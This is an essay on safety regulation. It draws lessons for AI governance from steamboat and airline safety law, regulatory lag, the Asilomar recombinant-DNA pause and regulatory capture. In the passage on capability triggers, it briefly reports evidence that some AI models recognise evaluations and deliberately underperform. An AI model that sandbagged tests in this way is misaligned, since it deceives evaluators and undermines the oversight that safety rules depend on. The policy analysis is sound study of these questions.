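- The rule demands enough. Suppose a law lowers the risk from a fast winner from 20% to 15% and requires nothing else. Both firms still race, and the chance of disaster is 15% instead of the 2% that careful firms would run. The gain from racing past a careful rival actually rises, from 0.6 to 8.6, because speed has become safer. A weak enough floor can even increase the total danger.
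- The authorities detect breaches. When every other lab obeys a limit, a lab that secretly exceeds it still improves its odds of winning, as Gan points out. The rule should therefore apply to something that inspectors can measure, and those inspectors should not depend on the firm's goodwill for their next contract.
- The penalties bite. A fine must exceed the gain from cheating after allowing for the chance of escape, and the firm must be able to pay it. It may also come too late, after the firm has won the prize. An order to slow down or stop takes effect during the race and works even against a firm with no money. Bova assumes in the main results that a company caught cutting corners must drop to half the speed of a careful one, and regards a complete ban as implausible, because history suggests that it is very difficult to bar a company from a market in which it has a strong foothold.

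## Steamboats and airlines: two competitive industries that became safer

The first American steamboat law, in 1838, met few of the conditions under which a binding rule changes what competitors do. The second, in 1852, met many more. Good records survive of how often boilers exploded before and after each law. Airlines offer a different test, because in 1978 Congress made them compete much harder but left their safety rules in place.

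### The Moselle and the law of 1838

The steamboat Moselle held the record for the trip from Cincinnati to St. Louis, and her owners profited from her speed. On 25 April 1838, moments after she left a landing near Cincinnati, all four of her boilers exploded at once. About 150 of the 260 to 280 passengers died or disappeared, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on early safety laws. Several states already required inspections, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that these laws applied only to travel within each state, which made them nearly useless on rivers that crossed many states. Congress passed a federal law that July.

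The 1838 Act required owners to have their hulls inspected every year and their boilers every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, and the owner paid them $5 for the hull and $5 for the boilers. The Act did not define a safe boiler. Ten years later, the federal Commissioner of Patents asked customs officers and others about the system (Mashaw, 2008, *Administration and "The Democracy"*). They told him that judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people they appointed. They also said that inspectors competed for the fees, and that because a boat called at ports in many districts, its captain could look for the most lenient inspector. The New York garages that tested their own customers' cars had much the same incentive to be lenient.

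Otherwise the Act relied mostly on punishment after an accident. Captains, engineers and pilots whose negligence killed someone could be charged with manslaughter, but prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years. Nine ended in conviction, and six of the nine penalties were wholly or partly cancelled. Juries did not want to convict a man of manslaughter for simple carelessness. Few victims sued, partly because, as Langlois and colleagues point out, many owners were too poor to be worth suing.

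The liability rule may even have made the industry less responsible. The law presumed negligence whenever a boiler exploded, so owners with money faced a serious risk of losing it, while owners who couldn't pay damages did not. The Commissioner heard that the rule had driven "many worthy and enterprizing steamboat proprietors" out of business and left the industry to less responsible people. This was hearsay, but one would expect that result when only some competitors can pay damages.

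An owner could therefore still choose his inspector and run his boilers at whatever pressure that inspector allowed. The Act required him to hire a competent engineer, but it did not require engineers to pass an examination, and some had served apprenticeships of only three months. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) counts at least 70 explosions between 1841 and 1848, which killed more than 600 people.

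### The Henry Clay and the law of 1852

On 28 July 1852, the Henry Clay caught fire on the Hudson River while racing another steamboat. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a much stricter steamboat law 33 days later. The law also responded to a series of boiler explosions. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, counts seven in the previous eight months, which killed more than 700 people. A Senate committee had already recommended many of the law's technical provisions in 1840.

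The 1852 Act set a maximum working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch for a new high-pressure boiler of standard size, and inspectors had to test such a boiler at 165. Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which they had to renew every year and could lose for negligence. The U.S. Congress also made it a crime, punishable by a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison, to weigh down a safety valve, which was an easy way to get more speed. These provisions made some of the most dangerous ways of winning a race illegal for every passenger boat, though they did not ban racing itself.

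Inspectors now received salaries, and owners paid their fees to the Treasury. If one local board ordered repairs, a board in another district could not cancel the order unless the boat's condition had changed. The main risk for a careless owner was now losing his licence to operate.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* criticises the Act for leaving inspection to local officials. The criticism is partly fair, since two local inspectors did the work in each main port, one for hulls and one for boilers, and Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that those in its own district had not been strict enough with owners. But nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the President, oversaw the local boards and heard appeals. They also met at least once a year to write rules, such as a ban on life preservers filled with cork dust and a requirement that boats post instructions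 for using life preservers in every stateroom.

The 1852 Act was vague in places too. An engineer only had to convince the board that his character, knowledge and experience made him safe. The main improvement was that salaried specialists with a common rulebook made these judgments, instead of an inspector whose fee depended on the owner.

Some owners had wanted stricter rules. Eastern owners tended to oppose new legislation, but western owners wanted a different inspection system, and steamboat owners and other businessmen pushed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that owners may have been trying to escape a prisoner's dilemma in which each saved money by hiring unqualified engineers. The owners may also have hoped to pass some training costs to the government.

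Boats that carried no passengers stayed under the old system for many years, and their owners could still choose a friendly inspector.

### How much the 1852 law achieved

The supervising inspectors reported 1,571 deaths on the western rivers in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the first figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If the first figure is halved to allow for this, deaths still fell by 60%.

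Traffic was growing, so the totals understate the improvement. By Langlois and colleagues' estimates, passengers and crew travelled 47% more miles on these rivers in the second five years than in the first. But boiler explosions had already been growing rarer for decades relative to traffic, as averages of the yearly rates show:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
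|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 54 | 390 |
| 1831–1838 | 20 | 208 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

The rate of explosions in the table more than halved after the 1838 Act, but Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of that Act once they allowed for the existing trend. They did find a significant effect of the 1852 Act. As a check, they tested 1848 and 1850 as false start dates for the 1852 Act and found no significant change at either date.

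They also extended the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the second law. On that trend, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual rate was 2.2 in both years. The law seems to have quickly brought about an improvement that the earlier trend would have taken many years to reach.

Better engineering may account for some of the improvement in steamboat safety. Most explosions happened at or near a landing, because the pump that fed the boilers ran off the main engine and stopped with it, while the fires kept burning. In the years just before 1852, owners widely adopted the "doctor" pump, which could supply water while the boat stood still. Glass water gauges that stayed clear became practical around 1850. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report explaining the Franklin Institute's experiments, which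 few people on the rivers had known about.

Statistics cannot fully separate the effects of these changes from those of a law passed at nearly the same time, because there are only 36 years of data. The law also helped spread the changes by requiring steam gauges and enough water even when a boat had stopped. Langlois and colleagues attribute the shift after 1852 especially to the pressure tests, but they suspect that government research may have done more for safety overall than regulation did. Mashaw is more confident that the Act itself succeeded.

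The Act did less about some other dangers. Scientific American counted 487 deaths on steamers in 1860, and collisions caused at least 308 of them.

### The Sultana and the law of 1871

The worst steamboat disaster happened while the 1852 Act was in force. On 27 April 1865 the Sultana exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 passengers aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. Over 1,700 people probably died. A boilermaker had at first insisted on a more thorough repair of the damaged boiler, but agreed to patch it under pressure from the crew. The boat was also badly overloaded, and the army paid for each man carried. The main problem was that nobody enforced the existing rules.

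In 1871 Congress therefore concentrated on enforcement. The new Act created a central Steamboat Inspection Service, and the codified law, *Regulation of Steam-Vessels*, placed a supervising inspector-general above the district inspectors. Masters and other officers now needed licences, as engineers and pilots already did. Inspectors could limit the number of passengers according to the boat's size.

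Owners could still neglect their equipment if an inspector failed to notice. In 1904 the General Slocum caught fire in New York with a church outing aboard, and about a thousand people died. The ship's hoses burst and its life preservers were rotten, although an inspector had approved them weeks earlier.

### Why aviation companies wanted federal rules

The United States had almost no federal aviation safety law in the early 1920s. Anyone could buy a surplus military plane and sell rides in it. Crashes frightened passengers, insurers and investors away from careful companies as well as reckless ones, so the industry's leaders asked the government for rules. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, said aviation was the only industry that favoured its own regulation. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put his department in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents.

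The leaders reasoned much as the nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island. Passengers also find it hard to tell which airline maintains its planes best. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that safety is arguably the most important quality of air travel, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly. An airline may lose customers after a crash, but Stamolampros, a researcher at Leeds University Business School, notes that an accident costs the airline much less than it costs society.

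The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now approves an aircraft in stages. A manufacturer must first use analysis and tests to show that its design meets the safety standards. A failure that would destroy the plane must be extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. The FAA then approves the factory's production system, and each finished plane needs its own certificate. An airline needs separate approval for its maintenance and training. When a dangerous fault appears in service, the FAA can order every American operator of that model to fix it, so no airline gains an advantage by putting off the repair. The manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking, which was a weakness with the Boeing 737 MAX.

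The 1926 Act had a different weakness, because the department that investigated crashes also ran the navigation beacons. After a crash killed a US senator in 1935, the department blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department. Congress later moved investigations elsewhere, and since 1975 a fully independent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, has conducted them, with an independence that NASA's safety staff lacked. The Board determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules or impose fines. Nobody can use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which keeps it somewhat apart from disputes over blame.

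Flying has become much safer under this system. The statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of dying worldwide fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, until a military helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts also contributed, so the decline alone cannot show how much the rules achieved.

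### Fiercer competition after 1978

Until 1978 a separate agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which routes an airline could fly and controlled its fares. Congress then phased out these controls but kept the FAA's safety rules. New airlines entered the market and fares fell. Many people worried that airlines with lower profits would spend less on safety.

*Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that the accident rate per flight was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from one in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to one in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Even the number of fatal accidents fell, from 6.3 a year under economic regulation to 3.8 afterwards, according to the Cato Institute's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*.

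Accident rates had been falling since at least the 1950s and stayed close to that trend after 1978, so competition does not deserve the credit for the improvement. But fiercer competition does not seem to have noticeably interrupted it.

The rate of accidents that started with equipment failures fell by 71%, more than the overall accident rate, which suggests that airlines did not skimp on maintenance. They did send engines to the workshop less often, but a study of 42 engines found that this did not make the engines more likely to shut down, so some of the earlier maintenance may have been unnecessary.

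New airlines had a worse safety record than established ones. In 1979–86, the risk of death per flight was one in 870,000 on 19 new airlines and one in 11.8 million on established ones. The figure for new airlines is uncertain because it depends on just three fatal crashes.

Deregulation also led commuter airlines with smaller planes to replace jets in many small towns. Counting intermediate stops, Rose puts the risk of a typical trip on these routes at about 0.6 deaths per million passenger trips by jet, 0.87 on the larger commuter airlines and around 2 by car. More frequent flights drew some people out of their cars, so travel on these routes may have become safer overall. Across the country, cheaper fares also drew people out of their cars. Rose doubts an estimate that this prevented 1,700 road deaths a year, but even a fifth of that would exceed the number of passengers who died on American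 airlines in any of the previous ten years.

### Profits and accidents

The worry about profits had some basis, however. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's profits in one year with its accidents in the next, so that the cost of an accident would not itself make profits look low. After allowing for differences such as the number and length of flights, she found that less profitable airlines had more accidents. If an airline's operating margin rose from 5% to 10%, its accident rate the next year was about 5% lower and its fatal accident rate more than 15% lower.

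The link between profits and safety was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines. For the smallest in the study, the same rise in profits was associated with about 20% fewer reported incidents, which are hazardous events that don't result in an accident. The largest airlines showed no such link. As possible reasons, Rose suggests that large airlines can borrow more easily when money is short, and that the public and the FAA may watch them more closely. The judgment-proof problem may also affect airlines close to bankruptcy.

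Rose says that her results are not a case for or against deregulation, because one would also need to know how deregulation changed profits and whether airlines had been spending the right amount on safety before it. She suggests that the FAA could use her results to decide where to direct its inspections. Her results and the accident record together suggest that financial pressure can weaken safety even in a closely regulated industry, but that the effect was small compared with the general improvement in safety.

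Airlines still had to follow safety rules after deregulation, so their record doesn't show how they would have behaved without those rules. The steamboats of the 1840s came closer to operating without safety rules, and they also became safer, though they improved much faster once the rules were properly enforced.

### What made these industries easier to regulate

Both industries put their own customers at risk, and usually their crews and expensive equipment too. Owners therefore had some reason to want safety even without a law, and some asked for rules that would bind their competitors. Regulators could measure much of what affected safety, such as boiler pressure or engine condition. One national government also had authority over nearly every competitor on the main routes.

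They also had a steady supply of accidents to learn from. Between 1848 and 1852, boilers on the western rivers exploded 10 to 17 times a year. Inspectors could compare boats that exploded with boats that did not, and voters could see that the first law was failing. Aviation had fewer accidents but many more warnings. In the 1980s, the airlines in Rose's study had about three accidents and 87 reported incidents per million departures.

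Steamboat and airline accidents were easy to see, and investigators could usually identify the vehicle and its owner. Refrigerator gases, by contrast, damaged the ozone layer for decades without a comparably visible sign. Even after the Sultana steamboat disaster, Congress and the industry were still able to respond.

This way of learning was still very deadly. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply that exploding boilers killed more than 1,500 people on the western rivers alone between the first law and the second. Learning this way would be far deadlier with a technology whose first serious accident could kill millions.

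## Regulatory lag

Regulatory lag is the time between a new hazard and an enforced rule that fits it. Congress took 14 years to replace the weak steamboat law of 1838 with a better one, but boilers changed little enough in that time for the new law to fit them. Slow legislation does more damage when the technology changes quickly.

### Where the time goes

Before a rule can protect anyone, people have to notice the hazard, agree to regulate it, pass a law, write the detailed requirements and enforce them. The United States was slow at almost every stage to regulate silica dust, which scars the lungs of people who drill or cut stone. Hundreds of workers died after digging a tunnel at Hawks Nest, West Virginia, in the early 1930s. Congress held hearings on the deaths in 1936 but did not pass a general workplace safety law until 1970. In 1974 the government's research institute recommended a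 limit of 50 micrograms of silica per cubic metre of air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which had been enforcing a weaker limit, adopted that figure in 2016 and began to enforce it the following year.

The detailed US workplace rule on silica took 42 years to write, longer than the law itself took to pass. Silica is an extreme case, but Congress's auditors found in 2012 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had needed more than seven years on average to issue a standard. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) blames the procedures and legal risks that have accumulated around American rulemaking. Agencies respond by avoiding formal rules and issuing informal guidance, which is quicker but less open to public scrutiny. Europe can be slow too. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and many of the duties for high-risk systems start only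 in December 2027.

Noticing the hazard may take longer with AI than it did with silica. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, which discusses robots that run on general AI models, Liu (2026) observes that employment statistics record whether a warehouse worker has a job but not which tasks a robot has taken over. Liu suggests measuring separately how long an effect takes to become visible, how long institutions take to respond once someone has verified it, and how long help takes to reach the people affected. A public statement or a preliminary consultation does not count as a response. Response speed alone can also mislead, because a regulator may respond quickly to the deployments it sees but see only a small share of all deployments.

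### How far a technology moves during the lag

If a technology's capability doubles every *d* months and the lag is *L* months, capability will have grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) by the time the rule takes effect.

The usual measure for AI agents comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It estimates the length of task, in human expert working time, that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) found that this length doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Its January 2026 estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 was about 4.3 months.

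| Lag | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 times | 7 times |
| 18 months | 6 times | 18 times |
| 36 months | 35 times | 330 times |

On the faster trend, a rule that legislators design for agents capable of one-hour tasks takes effect 18 months later, when agents can do 18-hour tasks. Halving the lag reduces this growth to its square root, from 18 times to about 4.

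The formula assumes a steady doubling time, which may be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. If the doubling time halved from 4.3 months to 2.15 midway through an 18-month lag, growth over the whole lag would be about 78-fold.

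METR's measure also leaves out a lot. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a computer, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Agents do worse on messier work. The human experts are new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone who knows the project. A success rate of 50% would also be too low for most jobs.

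METR's measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. In its January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

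Critics disagree about how much this affects the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

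Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical. An extrapolation from METR's data gives leading models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI found for real work inside the company, which would be about 12 minutes, and that the real-world figure is growing much more slowly. If he is right, rules lag less far behind the technology than the table suggests.

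The formula is more useful for comparing short and long lags than for predicting harm, because none of these figures measures danger. An agent that can do tasks 18 times as long may be no more dangerous than before, or it may have gained one harmful ability.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A legislature could avoid the lag by acting early, but it would then have to act before it knew much about the technology's effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Controls are easy to impose early, though hard to design well, and become slow and expensive once other industries, jobs and habits depend on the technology.

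Leaded petrol became harder to remove as the evidence against it grew. American companies began selling it in 1923, and several refinery workers soon died of lead poisoning. In 1925 some public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would poison people in the streets. A government committee studied 252 people for a few months, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study. A ban then would have inconvenienced a few companies. By the 1970s, when the evidence was much stronger, oil refineries and most of the country's car engines had been built around lead, and removing it from road fuel took until 1996.

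The experts of 1925 had reason to worry, so the dilemma is partly about how much evidence people demand. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to reverse, since society will often discover its mistakes late. This is good advice where a choice exists, but it helps less with a technology whose main danger is a single irreversible event.

### How a fixed definition ages

Even a timely law can go out of date if it sets its scope with a fixed number. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large AI models to assess catastrophic risks and be able to shut the models down. The bill covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million.

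In 2024 these two conditions described roughly the same models, but computing gets cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If the decline were steady, the cost would drop below $100 million after about 16 months. The law would then not apply to a developer who trained a model just above the computing threshold for less than $100 million.

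From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not lowered the dollar threshold. A model had to meet both to be covered, so the agency could have exempted more models but not extended coverage to cheaper ones.

Better training methods would also have weakened the bill's coverage. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose training used about 3% of the bill's computing threshold and reportedly cost $6.3 million. On one test of general ability, it beat leading models from a few months earlier. The bill would probably still have covered the richest developers, because they keep spending more on their newest models, but it would have missed cheaper models that had caught up with last year's most capable ones.

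An earlier version of the bill dealt with this by covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. Legislators removed that clause after technology companies objected. The clause would have gone out of date more slowly, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance to know whether the law applied, and courts might have had to judge those predictions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

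### The case for waiting

Dickinson thinks legislatures should usually leave new technologies alone. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to the lift and the chatbot, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The resulting laws can lock in early designs and favour established companies. The older law of fraud, contract and injury already applies to new machines, and judges can adapt it to the facts of each case.

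British law on early motor vehicles gives this argument some support. In 1865 Parliament limited steam vehicles on roads to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The vehicles that worried members weighed up to 14 tons, frightened horses and had killed people. But the law applied to any road vehicle not pulled by an animal, so it later covered cars of about one ton, and the speed limits lasted until 1896. Commentators have long blamed the law for Britain's late start in car-making, though *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* does not try to prove them right.

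Relying on the courts works badly, however, when the harm is irreparable or the firm can't pay damages. Dickinson wants the law to wait while the technology spreads, but a government can instead slow the technology while people learn more about it.

An example with invented numbers shows what that could be worth. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing gains of 100 a year and a 20% chance of causing losses of 300 a year, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Full use for ten years has an expected value of 20 a year, or 200 in total. If a year of study would reveal whether the technology is beneficial, waiting that year and then using it only if it is has an expected value of 0.8 × 9 × 100 = 720. If only use can reveal this, allowing a tenth of full use in the first year and expanding only if the technology proves beneficial has an expected value of 668, because a harmful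 technology then does only a tenth of the damage.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, analyse this choice between learning by doing and learning by waiting. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a technology can grow in each period and changes as evidence arrives. In their model, the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it tends to go too fast because it gains more from success than society does or bears less of the harm. If the firm chooses to go slower than the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and the regulator should let it slow down. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. It is also the only such rule that the regulator never has a reason to abandon halfway. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out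 competitive pressure, and it assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has spread.

### When the first disaster is the last

Safety laws have usually followed disasters. The sinking of the Titanic led to the first international convention on safety at sea. In 1938, the United States began requiring evidence that new drugs were safe, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people. People who worry about humanity's long-term future object that waiting for a disaster before regulating fails if society cannot recover from the first one.

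Suppose a technology has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a good law would cut that to 0.2%. A law passed after the first disaster still prevents most of the later ones, provided society survives the first. If society cannot recover from the first disaster, waiting for it before passing the law prevents nothing, and the chance of catastrophe over 50 years is 64%, the same as with no law. Passing the law at the start would reduce that chance to just under 10%.

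Smaller accidents might provide a warning in time to prevent a large one, but only if they share its causes and people draw the right lesson from them. Otherwise a government has to act on a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone.

Biologists managed this in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of work: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and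 agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions matched to their estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the work, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines came 23 months after the letter, no faster than many laws. The lag did little harm because the most worrying experiments had stopped, so the technology could not advance ahead of the rules.

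Several circumstances made this possible. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of the leading researchers knew each other. The NIH could withdraw money from anyone who ignored its guidelines. A scientist who delayed might miss a discovery, but little commercial money was at stake, since Genentech, the first major company in the field, was founded only in 1976. The biologists could also resume their experiments by using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. And they feared that if they did nothing, politicians would write stricter rules.

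The case has limits as a precedent. The guidelines were a condition of funding and did not bind private companies, and Congress considered several bills in the following years but passed none. The feared hazards also seem to have been small. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regard the pause as a mistake. So the episode is good evidence that institutions can act before an accident, but not that they prevented one. Frontier AI developers are also few, but no single funder controls them, and they lose far more from a pause than a university laboratory did.

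### Ways to shorten the lag

An early-warning system shortens the first stage. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes one for AI models that companies use internally, often before the public has access to them. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, thefts and signs of lost control to a government office, which would pass each report to specialists with a response already planned. The reporting form would be reviewed at least once a year, with a faster process for revising it when new kinds of risk emerge. Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot, because no American agency has the power to demand such reports. With voluntary reporting, companies may withhold the most embarrassing findings, and a large number of minor reports could hide a serious one.

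With capability triggers, legislators agree in advance that a certain test result will bring stricter rules into force, which avoids much of the argument about whether a hazard is real. These triggers stay useful for longer than a computing threshold, but they depend on the tests being accurate. Mehta notes evidence that some models can recognise an evaluation and deliberately underperform. Developers also have a reason to keep results just below the trigger level, so Mehta would base the normal requirements on past trends and use sudden triggers only to tighten them.

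One of Mehta's measures multiplies a model's training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. A model with a compute figure of 100, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.2 scores 10. If it were connected to more systems and its reach rose to 0.8, its score would rise to 40 and it would face stricter controls. The autonomy and reach scores are relative to the most advanced systems of the day, which keeps the scale current. But if every company's models became twice as autonomous at once, their autonomy scores would not change, and the measure would understate the increase in danger.

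Legislatures can also set the aim of a law and let an agency update the numbers. SB 1047 did this for one threshold and should have done it for both. Delegation lets the numbers change without a new statute, but the agency may be slow, as with silica, and unelected officials and the companies that lobby them gain influence. American agencies have also faced more legal risk since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws.

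Regulators can issue an emergency stop order much faster than a new rule. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash, but many other countries had already done so. This suggests that regulators can be reluctant to use a power that costs an industry billions. Fear of making an expensive mistake encourages officials to wait for proof. An order also cannot recall an AI model that anyone has been free to download.

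Expiry dates deal with rules that outlive their purpose. If a law lapses after, say, five years, legislators have to look at it again, and the red flag law might have been gone by 1870. But a useful law can also lapse because the legislature is busy or deadlocked. Federal security rules for high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew them, and the inspections stopped. Each renewal also gives the industry another chance to weaken the law, so an expiry date seems better suited to detailed requirements than to the basic power to inspect an activity and stop it.

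In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark made a more radical proposal, which Mehta summarises, to license private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wants and audit the regulators, who would compete to supervise AI companies. These regulators could probably hire experts and revise their methods faster than an agency can. But regulators who compete for clients may be lenient, as New York garages were when they tested their own customers' cars. The government would need to catch the lenient ones by checking outcomes. It can check car safety with crash tests, but it has no comparable test for a catastrophe that has never happened.

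## Regulatory capture

Public regulators can be as lenient as private ones, and the firms they oversee often have good reason to encourage leniency. Regulatory capture means steering a rule or a regulator towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. There are good theoretical reasons to expect capture to happen often, but it is much harder to prove in a particular case.

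### Why industry is the better-organised side

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler used American limits on oil imports as one of his main examples. He put their cost to the public at $5 billion a year or more. That was about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans, too little to make most of them study oil policy or change their vote. The gains went to a much smaller number of oil companies, which could afford lobbyists and campaign donations. A politician who refused such favours to ten industries would face ten rich opponents at the next election and win few votes in return.

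The oil companies could have asked for cash instead, but Stigler argued that a subsidy would have attracted new refiners, who would have taken a share of it. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to keep newcomers out, and noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had allowed no new major airlines since 1938.

Stigler claimed that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" and that it works mainly for their benefit. A critique in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that this claim is too strong. Stigler's own statistical results were mixed. As he predicted, states set stricter weight limits on lorries where lorries competed more directly with railways. But when he tried to explain why some states licensed occupations earlier than others, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

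Stigler wrote mostly about prices and entry. With safety rules, the concentrated gain often comes from weakening the rule. Suppose a weaker rule would save five firms $20 million a year each, but raise the yearly risk of death for 50 million people by one in a million, causing about 50 more deaths a year. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the harm is five times the firms' combined saving. Yet each firm would willingly spend $1 million on lobbying for the change, while hardly anyone would notice so small a risk. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this "corrosive" capture and believe it is now more common than the kind that keeps competitors out.

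### How firms influence regulators

Lobbying is the most visible channel for regulatory capture. Companies use arguments and donations, and they can also threaten to sue an agency or complain to the legislators who set its budget.

Companies also control much of the information that regulators need. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that in a complex field such as finance, an honest regulator may end up favouring the industry because nobody outside it understands the products well enough. Moss and Carpenter explain in *Conclusion* that he thinks such regulation can still be better for the public than banning the products or leaving them unregulated.

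Officials who hope for a job in the industry they regulate have a reason not to offend it. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that an offshore inspector had examined one company's oil platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company, and had found no violations.

A shared outlook can lead to capture without any personal reward. Regulators who spend their working lives with an industry's managers may come to see problems as the managers do, and sincerely believe that they are serving the public. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Keeping regulators at a distance from the industry would reduce it, but they would then know less about what they regulate.

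Finally, firms can support rules that their smaller competitors find harder to afford. A $10 million compliance bill is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but could ruin one with $20 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that small firms bear a heavier burden even under rules that improve health or safety on balance. Large drug companies can afford the required trials more easily than small ones, and many small banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010. A heavier burden on small firms is therefore weak evidence of capture by itself.

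### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone concludes that an industry has captured a policy:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Many claims of capture show only that an industry benefited, or that it had a motive. Stigler encouraged this by advising economists to infer a law's true purpose from its effects. But almost any rule makes somebody richer, so economists who look for a winner will nearly always find one. In 1927, for example, American radio regulators refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting. This protected existing stations, and scholars came to treat it as a classic case of capture. When David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined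 the historical record, they found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

Engstrom (2013) points out that any claim of capture depends on what one thinks the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could look for the public interest in the statutes Congress has passed. Researchers could then compare a regulator's decisions with those statutes, but they would miss cases where the industry shaped the statute itself.

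Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, since companies rarely write down an intention to harm the public. An agency may therefore be captured even when no one can prove it, and legislators often have to act before such evidence appears.

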